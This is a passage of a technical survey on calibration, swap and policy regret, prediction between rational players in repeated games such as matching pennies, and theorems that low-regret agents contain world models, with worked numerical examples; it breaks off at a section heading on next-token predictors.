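Calibration is useful to people who act on forecasts, even when it reflects no foresight. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) consider a decision maker who always takes the action that would be best if the forecast were true. They show that the decision maker's regret equals the calibration score, measured with the loss function that the decision problem defines. This regret is relative to every rule that replaces the action taken at each forecast value with another, such as "when the forecast is 20%, act as if it were 60%". Regret against rules that consistently replace one action with another is called *swap regret*.

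If the ordinary calibration score goes to zero, this regret goes to zero for every decision problem with bounded losses. The forecaster does not need to know what the decisions are.

Suppose that carrying an umbrella incurs a loss of 30 and getting wet a loss of 100. If rainy and dry days alternate, someone who trusts a constant 50% forecast of rain carries an umbrella every day and loses 30 a day. No other way of using these forecasts would give a smaller loss, so the regret is zero. Someone who knew the pattern would carry an umbrella only on rainy days and lose an average of 15 a day.

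Some decision makers need less than calibration. In 2023 Robert Kleinberg and colleagues introduced *U-calibration*, which measures the largest regret against a fixed action over all decision problems with bounded losses. Their algorithm keeps it to order $\sqrt{T}$, below the lower bound for calibration error. In 2024 Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu achieved order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ for the largest swap regret over the same problems.

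### Bookkeeping or prediction

Perdomo and Recht describe defensive forecasting as bookkeeping, since its guarantees do not require the future to resemble the past. Past performance does carry over to new rounds if all rounds are independent draws from a single distribution. Then, on a new draw, a randomly chosen past version of the forecaster has an expected excess loss of at most the forecaster's regret bound divided by the number of rounds, $T$. For a bound of 283 over 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.03.

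Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, hold that passing tests makes probabilities correct. In their game, a sceptic starts with one unit of money, bets at the forecaster's odds and may never go into debt. The forecaster fails if the sceptic becomes infinitely rich. Each betting strategy is a test, and a randomized forecaster can pass it if it knows the strategy in advance. It can also pass countably many tests at once, because a sceptic who divides the money among the strategies becomes infinitely rich if any one of them succeeds. This covers every test that a given formal language can express, since there are only countably many.

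*Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) supports this view. It proves that any two sequences of forecasts that meet its calibration criterion must agree in the long run, and concludes that the agreed values can count as objective probabilities, relative to the information used. To see why they must agree, suppose one forecaster keeps announcing probabilities at least 0.1 higher than another's. A sufficiently rich set of tests includes one that selects those rounds, and at least one forecaster must fail it because the frequency of ones can't match both forecasts.

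When the list of tests is short, there is a strong case for calling a pass bookkeeping rather than foresight, because even a forecaster that is always wrong can pass. If there is a test for every computable pattern, a forecaster can pass only if its forecasts converge to whichever computable pattern the sequence follows, and passing then seems close to prediction. The reflective-oracle predictor, which Kusum shows also has a calibration property on every sequence, comes close to this ideal. But Vovk and Shafer warn that a sceptic who divides the money among too many strategies gets rich very slowly. A strategy that starts with a millionth of the money must double its share 20 times before it matters, and the forecasts can be poor until then.

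Forecasts that pass every test can still lead to bad decisions when actions affect outcomes. In an example of Vovk's, a decision maker chooses 0 or 1, and the outcome always matches the choice. Choosing 0 gives a loss of 1 if the outcome is 0 and 2 if it is 1. Choosing 1 gives a loss of 2 if the outcome is 0 and no loss if it is 1. A decision maker who believes that the outcome will always be 0 chooses 0 every time and loses 1 per round. The forecasts are correct in every round, so no test can refute them, but choosing 1 every time would have led to no loss.

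## Opponents that respond to the learner

A sequence can depend on the learner because another agent with its own goals produces it. Matching pennies is the standard small example. Players A and B each turn a coin to heads or tails without seeing the other's coin. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
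|---|---|---|
| A plays heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| A plays tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the others. The only equilibrium here is for both players to toss fair coins. Each player can then predict the other's probabilities but not the next face. We might expect players who meet repeatedly to learn at least these probabilities.

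### Why rational players fail to predict each other

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, showed that two rational players can fail to learn to predict each other's behavior if each is unsure of the other's payoffs. A player *learns to predict* if the average squared difference between their forecast probabilities and the actual probabilities of the opponent's actions goes to zero. In the paper's story, the winner receives an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which sides of the two players' coins are showing, and only the winner knows how much the prize is worth to them. In the theorem, each payoff shifts once, before play begins, by a random amount from a small interval, and each player learns only their own payoffs.

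The argument is simplest when the players care only about the current round. Suppose B's payoff is −1.02 for a match on heads, −0.97 for a match on tails, 1.01 for playing heads against tails and 0.99 for playing tails against heads. B is indifferent between the two faces only if it forecasts that A will play heads with probability 198/399, or about 0.496. At any other forecast, a rational B plays one face with certainty. The forecasts depend only on past moves, and only finitely many histories are possible by any given round, so randomly drawn payoffs have zero probability of making B exactly indifferent at one of these forecasts. The same is true of A.

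So in every round each player is certain to play one face, and one of them loses. If the coins match, for example, B loses. B chose the better face given its forecast, so it must have given the face A played a probability of about one half or less, although A was certain to play it. Over 10,000 rounds, the two players together make at least 10,000 forecasts that are off by about a half or more.

The failure comes from a feedback loop. If B has been alternating, A may forecast tails and play tails. But if B is also a good forecaster, B expects A to play tails and plays heads, which makes A's forecast wrong.

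Foster and Young show that patient players cannot settle into a predictable pattern that benefits both if the game is close to zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is nearly the other's loss. If both predicted well for a long stretch, neither could expect much more than zero. But if A were nearly certain to play heads in one of those rounds, B could win about 1 in that round and then toss a fair coin in every later round, which is worth about zero. So both players would have to randomize for many rounds in a row. That would require them to be exactly indifferent throughout, which again has probability zero.

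The theorem covers every learning rule based on observed moves, as long as the players optimize perfectly and value later rounds less than earlier ones. If the interval of payoff shifts is small enough, then with probability one some player never learns to predict, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. For other finite games with normally distributed payoff shifts, this failure has a positive probability but need not be certain.

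### Beliefs that leave out the actual opponent

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a related result for rational players who know each other's payoffs: they learn to predict each other if each gives some positive prior probability to the other's actual strategy. Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) showed how hard this condition is to meet.

In one of his examples, each player in matching pennies believes that the other always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses a fair coin every round, and gives each possibility some weight. A player with these beliefs can learn any of the three strategies, but should then use what it learns. An optimal plan for A is to play either side in round 1 and repeat B's first move in every later round. The corresponding plan for B is to play the opposite of A's first move in every later round.

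Suppose both start with heads. From round 2 onward, A plays heads and B plays tails. After round 2, A has seen B play both faces, so the only hypothesis left is the fair coin. Every move is equally good against a fair coin, so A keeps playing heads and loses every later round while remaining certain that B is tossing a coin.

Adding strategies to the beliefs does not help. For every deterministic strategy of A, there is a strategy of B that beats it in every round, much like the diagonal sequence of a predictor. If A's strategy is a best reply to its beliefs, A cannot learn that opponent's strategy. Nachbar assumes that the set of strategies the players can learn is *neutral*, meaning roughly that it treats both players and all actions alike and includes simple variants of its members. Under this assumption, in matching pennies and many other games, no beliefs let the players both learn every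 strategy in the set and have best replies that belong to it.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to be able to learn only the strategies that an optimizing opponent would use. An opponent who beats A may also be lowering its own payoff. This restriction makes learning possible in many coordination games, in which both players gain by making the same choice, but it doesn't help in matching pennies, where the strategy that beats A is the one B should want to play.

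### Learning rules that do reach equilibrium

The survey *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* (Young, 2007) identifies two assumptions behind the theorem about uncertain payoffs. The possible payoffs must fill an interval. If they come from a finite or countable list, the players can design forecasting rules around that list, and the result can fail. The players must also optimize exactly, since a player who only nearly optimizes can randomize without being exactly indifferent. Young considers the uncertainty more important, because there is little evidence that people optimize exactly but good reason to think they do not know each other's payoffs.

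Foster and Young used the second loophole in 2003 to design a rule based on hypothesis testing:

1. The player guesses at random the probabilities with which the opponent chooses each action.
2. It plays a *smoothed* best reply to this guess, which favours the better action but still randomizes.
3. From time to time it compares the guess with the opponent's actual frequencies over the next $s$ rounds. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, it makes a new random guess. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

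If all players use this rule and slowly lengthen the tests while tightening the tolerance, their round-by-round behaviour converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria in any finite game. In matching pennies, both players end up choosing heads with probability close to one half. Each forecasts the other's probabilities well but still cannot reliably predict whether the other will play heads or tails next.

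The random search matters, since Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2006 that no rule leads to equilibrium in every game if it ignores the other players' payoffs and responds only to the last $s$ rounds of play.

Low regret leads to a weaker condition called *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution over the players' joint actions under which no player would gain, on average, by switching to one fixed action while the others' actions stayed the same. If every player has sublinear regret, the observed frequencies of joint actions approach the set of these distributions. Young describes a simple rule with sublinear regret, called regret matching, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to how much better it would have done so far than the actions actually played.

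In matching pennies, the only coarse correlated equilibrium gives each of the four pairs of faces a probability of one quarter, but these frequencies don't determine the order of play. Suppose A keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, tails while B keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, heads. Each pair comes up a quarter of the time, and neither player has any regret at the end of each block of four rounds. Yet either player could win every round by noticing the other's pattern.

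### Averages that settle while play cycles

In a zero-sum game, low regret brings the average strategies close to equilibrium. Matching pennies allows a short proof. Let a lost round count as a loss of 1 and a won round as 0, so the two players' losses add up to $T$ over $T$ rounds. Let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be the average probabilities with which A and B play heads. A's best fixed face would have lost $T(\tfrac12 - |\bar b - \tfrac12|)$ rounds in expectation, and B's would have lost $T(\tfrac12 - |\bar a - \tfrac12|)$. Subtracting both from $T$ gives

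$$\frac{R_A + R_B}{T} = \left|\bar a - \tfrac12\right| + \left|\bar b - \tfrac12\right|,$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two regrets. If both are sublinear, both averages must approach one half.

The probabilities in individual rounds need not do so. Suppose both players use Hedge for 10,000 rounds with the recommended learning rate $\eta \approx 0.0235$, and each sees the other's probability after every round, so that chance plays no part. Let $a$ and $b$ be A's and B's probabilities of heads. After each round, A's log odds of heads rise by $\eta(2b-1)$, and B's fall by $\eta(2a-1)$. A starts with a probability of 0.9, and B with 0.5.

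| Round | A's probability of heads | B's probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 171 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 341 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 512 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 683 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

B moves towards tails because A favours heads. A then follows B to tails, B goes back to heads, and the cycle starts again. After 683 rounds, both averages are within 0.01 of one half, but A is slightly further from equilibrium than at the start. The cycles keep widening, and by the end of the run each player's probability swings between about 0.04 and 0.96.

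Hedge guarantees regret of at most 127 for A, whose starting weights are uneven, and at most 59 for B. By the formula above, the two averages then differ from one half by at most 0.019 in total. Someone who knew only the averages would give each face a probability of about one half on the next round, although at times one player has a probability of about 96% of playing a particular face. The last-iterate guarantees described earlier do not prevent this, because they assume an environment with fixed probabilities.

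*Fictitious play*, an older rule in which each player best-responds to the opponent's past frequencies, shows the same split. In matching pennies, the frequencies approach one half and each player comes to believe that the other is tossing a fair coin, although, as Nachbar notes, typically neither is randomizing. In some larger games, even the frequencies never settle, and play follows cycles that an outside analyst can easily see but the players don't detect.

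### Regret that counts the opponent's reactions

Ordinary regret scores each alternative on the moves the opponent actually made, even if the alternative would have provoked different ones. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, illustrate the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
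|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| Learner defects | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

The strategy *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two players who use it cooperate throughout and earn 6,000 each over 10,000 rounds. The learner's ordinary regret is still 4,000, because always defecting would have earned 10,000 against an opponent who cooperated in every round. But a tit-for-tat opponent would have stopped cooperating after round 1, so always defecting would have earned only about 2,001.

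Defecting is better against any fixed move by the opponent, so a learner can have sublinear ordinary regret only if it defects in nearly every round. Against tit-for-tat, such a learner gets a payoff of about 2,000 and has almost no regret.

*Policy regret*, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari studied in 2012, replays the game from the start for each alternative. With the loss $f_t$ depending on all the learner's actions so far, it is

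$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_1, \dots, x_t) - \min_{x} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x, \dots, x).$$

If a round's loss is 1 minus the payoff, tit-for-tat has zero policy regret in the example, because always cooperating does equally well and always defecting does much worse. Guarantees on policy regret typically require that the loss depend only on the learner's last few actions, but in a repeated game one early move can affect the losses in every later round.

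Liu and colleagues define *repeated policy regret*, in which the comparator may also react to the history and change its strategy over time. The opponent's response rule stays fixed, but its moves change with the comparator's. Two tit-for-tat players have a repeated policy regret of at most 0.4, the gain from defecting in the final round.

Without restrictions, no learner can keep this regret sublinear. In a coin-guessing game, for example, the opponent can always show the side that the learner is less likely to guess, which forces at least 5,000 expected errors in 10,000 rounds. As with dynamic regret, a comparator that can change its strategy freely makes no errors. A comparator that must keep one strategy can also avoid all errors if it has perfect memory, because it can count the rounds and follow a fixed list of guesses.

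A second game shows that the opponent's memory must be limited too. It adds two opening moves for the opponent, $M_1$ and $M_2$, to a prisoner's dilemma. In round 2, the opponent copies the learner's first action if it opened with $M_1$ and plays the opposite action if it opened with $M_2$. It then repeats its round-2 action forever. Knowing the learner's strategy, the opponent picks the opening that makes permanent defection at least as likely as permanent cooperation. The learner's expected payoff is then at most 2.5 per round, while a comparator with the right first action gets at least 3. The regret is at least about 5,000 after 10,000 rounds, even though this comparator plays the same action throughout.

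Capping the length of the opponent's memory is not enough, because the opponent in this game only needs to remember one round at a time and can use its latest action to carry information forward indefinitely. Liu and colleagues instead require the influence of older rounds on a player's probabilities to fade exponentially. If this holds for the opponent and the comparator, and the comparator changes slowly, sublinear repeated policy regret is possible. The general method relies on an optimization step that may be intractable, but they also give a more practical algorithm for opponents whose strategies change slowly.

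### Predicting a low-regret agent from outside

An observer outside the game avoids the feedback loop because the agent has no reason to react to the observer's predictions. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) studies this case for companies that sell advertising by auction and want to predict how advertisers will respond to a change in prices. In the paper's model, an agent repeatedly chooses among $k$ options, each with a fixed average value and a public cost that changes from round to round. The observer sees the costs and the agent's choices but never the rewards.

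If two options are equally good, nobody can predict which one the agent will take. Alaei and colleagues therefore score the observer by the regret it would have if it made the predicted choices itself. Their algorithm keeps track of all the sets of values that are consistent with the agent's choices and with a known limit $f(T)$ on the agent's regret. It predicts the option that is best for the largest share of them. The observer's regret is at most of order

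$$k^4\,(f(T) + 1)\log T.$$

If the best option always beats the others by at least some fixed margin, this also limits the number of wrong predictions, but the limit is loose. For two options and an agent with zero regret, the constants in the proof give a limit of about 29,000 wrong predictions over a million rounds, or 0.029 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 20,000, which is useless because it exceeds the number of rounds.

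Some regret is unavoidable even if the agent always chooses perfectly. Suppose there are $k$ options, and in each of the first $k/2$ rounds a different pair is free and everything else is too expensive. One option in the pair is worth 1 and the other is worth nothing. The agent may already know which is which, but the observer has never seen it choose between them and has to guess. The observer therefore loses one half per round on average, for a total of $k/4$, or 25 if there are 100 options.

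When the costs don't change, finding a good option is much easier. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer that, like the copier, always names the agent's previous action as the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent's regret is at most $f(T)$, the observer's regret is at most $1 + f(T)$. If the agent alternates between two equally good actions, neither the agent nor the observer has any regret, but the observer never names the agent's next action.

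An observer may learn very little about the agent's other preferences from its choices. Suppose the agent always picks the first of two actions. It has zero regret whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or both 0.5. Whatever rewards the observer estimates, the average error per round is at least 0.25 in one of these cases, or at least 2,500 in total after 10,000 rounds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that low regret alone lets an observer identify the best action but not the reward function.

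An agent that sometimes takes worse actions can reveal more about the rewards. In the *Boltzmann* model, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its current estimate of the action's reward and $\beta$ measures how strongly it favours better actions. For example, if $\beta = 2$ and the agent settles into choosing one of two actions 73% of the time, their rewards differ by $\tfrac12 \ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 0.5. An observer who knows $\beta$ can recover all the differences between rewards this way if the agent keeps trying every action and its estimates converge to the true rewards.

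## Whether low regret requires a model of the environment

When its only rules are "always 0" and "always 1", Hedge can compute every forecast from one stored number, the count of ones minus the count of zeros. It has low regret on every sequence but contains nothing resembling a model of whatever produces the bits. According to several theorems published since 2025, an agent with low regret must contain a predictive model of its environment. Hedge doesn't contradict these theorems because they use a much stricter kind of regret, measured against the best possible policy in an environment with fixed probabilities and over many goals instead of one.

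The model is a table of *transition probabilities*. For every state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$, it gives the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. Anyone who has the table can simulate the environment under any plan.

### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover this table by giving an agent goals and watching its first action. The paper assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state and does not randomize. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The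 agent has *failure rate* $\delta$ if, for every goal up to some depth, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best policy.

Suppose a robot's grasp picks up a block with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to find this number. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press a red button, then attempt the grasp 100 times and succeed at most $k$ times;
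- press a blue button, then attempt the grasp 100 times and succeed more than $k$ times.

The robot cannot influence whether a grasp succeeds, so the red branch's best chance of success is the probability that 100 attempts produce $k$ successes or fewer. This is 0.46 for $k = 29$ and 0.55 for $k = 30$, so an optimal robot presses blue for every $k$ up to 29 and red from 30 onward. The observer raises $k$ from zero, sees the switch at 30 and estimates the probability of a successful grasp as 30/100.

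A less competent robot may switch elsewhere, but not far away. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can choose the less likely branch only if that branch is at least half as likely as the other, so any switch from blue to red must fall between 28 and 32. In general, with $n$ attempts (a depth of $2n+1$) and a true probability $p$, the error of the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n(1-\delta)}},$$

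or 0.065 in this case. Even a very poor agent reveals a lot if the goals are long enough. One that succeeded only 1% as often as the best policy, but kept to that standard over 10,000 attempts, would reveal the robot's 0.3 to within 0.046. Rare transitions are harder to recover. With 100 attempts, a grasp that worked 0.5% of the time would look like one that never works, because the most likely number of successes is zero in both cases.

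Richens and colleagues prove that even a policy that is optimal for every goal concerning only the next step implies no useful bound on any transition probability. If the goal is to hold the block after the next action, the best choice is the action most likely to achieve this, whether the two actions' chances of success are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.49. Longer goals make it possible to estimate a transition probability from the agent's choices, because the agent must compare that probability with a known number, roughly $k/n$.

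Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem applied to none of them. Even so, the average error of the recovered table shrank like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 4%.

The theorem shows that the policy encodes the table, but not that the agent consults it when planning. The conference proceedings list the work as Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), *General agents need world models*, with "need" in place of "contain", though "contain" describes the result more exactly. The result is still stronger than the *good regulator theorem* of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), which people often cite for the same conclusion. According to Richens and colleagues, that theorem shows only that a certain kind of controller must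 have a deterministic policy, which might take the same action in every state.

### How much depends on the choice of goals

To choose a button, the robot has to judge whether the grasp probability is above or below about $k/100$. Giving the agent these goals is therefore close to asking it for the table directly, which makes the conclusion less surprising. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object that this class of goals feels unnatural and that the theorem needs an agent that can pursue many of them.

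Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that simpler goals are enough. Each goal is a choice between two sequences, "succeed in all of the next $r$ attempts" or "fail in all of the next $s$ attempts", and the error shrinks like $(\log n)/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the robot, with $s = 100$, an optimal agent prefers the successes up to $r = 29$ and the failures from $r = 30$, which places the probability of success between 0.297 and 0.302. But each sequence then has a chance of less than one in a quadrillion. An agent could ignore such goals without any practical loss, so its competence at ordinary tasks gives little reason to expect it to choose correctly here.

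The observer also has to know in advance that the agent is competent. If the robot switched at $k = 50$, it would look like an optimal agent with a grasp success rate of 0.5, even though the true rate is 0.3. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves more generally that if an agent is not competent at the goals it can reach, one can construct a false model under which the same policy performs well, so the policy alone does not identify the true model. Richens and colleagues note that if the agent is instead competent by the standards of its own beliefs, their method recovers those beliefs, which may be wrong.

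### From regret to bets

An agent can avoid revealing anything by randomizing. If the robot chooses a button by coin toss, it succeeds with probability one half whatever the grasp probability is, so its failure rate never exceeds 0.5. Cifuentes proves that the recovery still works for randomizing agents with a failure rate below one half.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows randomizing and replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on the average. The proof treats the choice of button as a bet. The two branches have success probabilities that add up to 1, so we can write them as $\tfrac12 + m$ and $\tfrac12 - m$, where $m$ is the *margin*. If the agent chooses the worse branch with probability $w$, its chance of success is at most $\tfrac12 + m - 2mw$. Nayebi defines regret as the shortfall from the best possible chance, divided by that chance. For an agent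 that plays its chosen branch perfectly, this comes to

$$\text{regret} = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m},$$

and for any other agent it is higher.

With a margin of 0.25, the fraction is 2/3, so an agent with a regret of 0.02 makes the wrong bet with probability at most 0.03. With a margin of 0.01, an agent with the same regret can make the wrong bet more than half the time. Low regret therefore guarantees correct bets only where one branch is clearly better.

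Theorem 1 in Nayebi's paper turns this into a bound on the recovered table in three steps:

1. For each transition, the observer adds up the probabilities with which the agent bets on "more than $k$", for $k$ from 0 to $n$. For an optimal agent, this sum is the median number of successes, which is within 1 of $np$.
2. Bets with a margin below some chosen value $\gamma$ may all be wrong. They occur only near the median, and there are at most about $t\sqrt{n}$ of them, where $t = \sqrt{(1+2\gamma)/(1-2\gamma)}$.
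3. For the other bets, the identity limits the total probability of choosing wrongly to the total regret divided by $c = 4\gamma/(1+2\gamma)$.

Dividing by $n$ and averaging over all transitions gives

$$\text{average error} \le \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\text{average regret}}{c} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

For $\gamma = 0.25$, an average regret of 0.02 and 10,000 attempts, the first term is 0.017 and the second is 0.03. Ignoring the last term, the recovered probabilities are off by at most about 0.05 on average. Longer goals reduce only the first term. Since $c$ is below 1, the bound never falls below the average regret.

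### What an average can hide

The number of states determines how good an average error of 0.05 is. The probabilities of all the next states add up to 1, so in an environment with 50 states they average 0.02. A table of zeros would then have an average error of 0.02, which is lower than 0.05.

An agent can meet the theorem's condition in that environment without knowing anything about it. Suppose it always bets on "at most $k$" and then acts at random until it has made all its attempts. For a transition with probability $p$, this bet is wrong for about a fraction $p$ of the values of $k$, so the agent's average regret is about 0.02. The recovered table is all zeros. The theorem remains true, but it implies that the agent knows something about the environment only when the average regret is well below 1 divided by the number of states. Richens and colleagues' stricter condition excludes this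 agent, because it would almost never achieve the robot's goal for small values of $k$.

A third condition, between the other two, requires competence on most goals. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) apply it to agents that know which actions are worth attempting in which states, such as grasping a block only when the hand is next to it. They prove that the policy of a competent agent encodes a *partial* model, which covers only those combinations of state and action. If an agent's chance of success is within 0.1 of the best possible on 95% of tasks up to depth 1,000, the probability that an entry in the recovered model is off by more than about 0.03 is below 0.05%.

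This figure relies on the assumption that failures on different tasks are independent. That is doubtful for the goals in the proof, because a robot that misjudges its grasp when $k = 40$ will probably also misjudge it when $k = 41$.

### Agents that cannot see the state

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that receive only partial information about the state, but the goals still refer to the true states. In this setting, the robot can pursue its goals optimally by pressing a button and acting at random, so only the choice of button requires knowledge. The agent may even achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need the transition probabilities. For example, if all states look the same, the transition probabilities make no difference to what the agent should do.

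In Nayebi's bets for this setting, the agent predicts whether a given series of actions will produce one of a given set of observation sequences. If half of these bets have a margin of at least 0.25 and the agent's average regret is 0.02, its average probability of choosing wrongly on those bets is at most 0.06. Nayebi requires here that each side be the clear favourite in a fair share of cases, which rules out the trick of always making the same bet.

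An agent also needs memory to achieve low regret on such bets. Suppose a traffic light shows amber both between green and red and between red and green, and the agent has to bet on the next colour. If its memory does not distinguish the two situations, it must bet on red with the same probability in both, and its average regret over the two is one half, whatever that probability is. Nayebi's memory theorem generalizes this to any two histories that end with the same observation but have opposite best bets, each better than the alternative by a clear margin.

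These bets do not reveal how likely the outcomes are. If an event has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9, the correct bet is the same, and Nayebi proves that in some environments no collection of such bets can separate the two cases. The 0-1 loss has the same weakness. The remedy is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and to vary that chance. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of the recovered probability is at most

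$$2 \times \text{average regret} + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.005, this is 0.0125, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.11.

### What competence does not reveal

Even a perfect table leaves some questions about the environment unanswered. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, and a hidden fair coin determines whether a lamp lights. In one environment, the lamp lights on heads whichever button the agent presses. In another, the first button lights the lamp on heads and the second lights it on tails. Each button lights the lamp half the time in both environments, so the two tables are identical.

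Suppose the agent presses the first button and the lamp lights. If it had pressed the second button, the lamp would have lit in the first environment and stayed dark in the second. Nayebi uses a pair of models with this structure to prove that low regret does not, in general, determine the answers to *counterfactual* questions about what would have happened in the same circumstances after a different action. Environments without chance are an exception, because the table already gives the outcome of every action.

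An agent also doesn't need to represent distinctions that none of its goals depend on. If no bet depends on whether amber follows red or green, the agent loses nothing by forgetting the previous colour. Nayebi therefore describes the required model as relative to the set of tasks.

### Why Hedge needs no model

The table compares the assumptions behind Hedge's bound with those of the two main theorems.

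| | Hedge | Richens and colleagues | Nayebi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Any sequence, even an adversary's | Fixed probabilities, fully observed | Fixed probabilities, fully or partly observed |
| Task | Predict the next bit | Every goal up to some depth | A set of bets, on average |
| Benchmark | The best rule in a chosen class | The best policy for each goal | The best bet in each case |

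Regret depends heavily on the benchmark. On the alternating sequence, Hedge's regret against the two constants is only about 0.003 per round. Nayebi's measure uses the best bet in each round as the benchmark, and that bet is always right, so Hedge's average regret equals its error rate, 0.503. An agent with regret that high can be ignorant of the pattern without contradicting any of the theorems.

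On this sequence, Hedge's stored count distinguishes the two situations, since it is −1 after each 0 and 0 after each 1. But Hedge responds to the difference in the wrong direction. An agent could have the information in memory and still do badly, which is why the theorems start with assumptions about performance.

No agent can satisfy the theorems' conditions against an adversary. The adversary can hold the agent's chance of success to one half or less in every round, while a bettor who knew the adversary's choice would always be right. The agent's regret by Nayebi's measure is therefore at least 0.5. There may also be no fixed table to recover, because the adversary can change how it responds.

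The number of goals matters even when the environment is fixed and the agent is optimal. Harwood and colleagues calculate how much an observer learns from a policy that is optimal for a single reward. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ policies that choose one action per state. If the observer initially considers every table equally likely, each policy is the optimal one for an equal share of the tables, since swapping the labels of the actions turns one optimal policy into another. Learning the optimal policy therefore provides exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information.

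For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while the full table contains 1,900 independent probabilities. The policy gives the best action in each state but little information about how likely each outcome is. Similarly, an observer of a low-regret agent can identify the best action without learning the rewards. The calculation covers only optimal policies that neither randomize nor use memory, and Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy must contain.

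## Next-token predictors and language models against an adversary

A next-token predictor gives a probability to each possible next symbol of a sequence, based on the symbols before it. Developers train language models this way on text, where the symbols, called *tokens*, are words and pieces of words. The same training works on an opponent's past moves. In *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) ask when a learner that acts on such predictions has low regret against an adversary absent from the training data.

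### Acting on an accurate forecast

Suppose the predictor has learned the distribution of the training sequences exactly, and the learner takes the action with the highest expected payoff under the forecast. On new sequences from the same source, no fixed action does better in expectation, because the learner's action is at least as good in every round. Mohri and colleagues conclude that the expected regret is at most zero, but their proof covers only actions chosen in advance. The best action in hindsight also benefits from luck, but this advantage per round shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

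The same learner fails against an adversary. Because it is deterministic, its regret on its diagonal sequence is at least 0.5 per round.

The remedy is a softer response, called a *quantal best response*, in which the learner takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\sqrt{T}\,u}$, where $u$ is the action's expected payoff under the forecast. For example, if the learner is guessing bits for $T = 10{,}000$ rounds and the forecast probability of a 1 is 0.5, it guesses 1 half the time. At 0.51 it guesses 1 with probability 0.88, and at 0.6 it almost certainly guesses 1.

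Softening does not help if the forecasts ignore the data. A predictor that always gives a 1 the probability 1/3 makes the learner guess 0 practically every time, so on a sequence of all ones it is nearly always wrong. (The paper names all zeros as the bad sequence, apparently by mistake.)

### An urn that imitates Hedge

Mohri and colleagues call a predictor *low-regret* if the softened response to it has sublinear regret on every sequence. Their example is the Pólya urn, which starts with one ball for each symbol and gains another ball for a symbol each time that symbol appears. The forecast for a symbol is its share of the balls. For bits, this is Laplace's rule.

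Let $d$ be the number of ones minus the number of zeros so far. In round $t$, the log odds that the softened response guesses 1 are

$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{t+1}\, d.$$

For Hedge with the two constants as its rules, the log-odds are $\eta d$. The urn is therefore a version of Hedge whose learning rate falls over time. With $T = 10{,}000$, the rate is 33 in round 2, falls below Hedge's recommended 0.0235 around round 4,250 and ends at 0.01.

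In the early rounds, the learner follows the leading bit with near certainty, which an adversary can exploit. Its regret bound is therefore of order $(\log T + \log |A|)/\sqrt{T}$ per round for a set $A$ of actions, slightly worse than Hedge's. For bits and 10,000 rounds, the standard analysis of Hedge with a falling learning rate bounds the total regret at about 179, compared with 59 for a well-chosen fixed rate. On the alternating sequence, the learner makes about 5,076 errors because the urn counts bits and ignores their order.

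### Switching to the urn when regret is high

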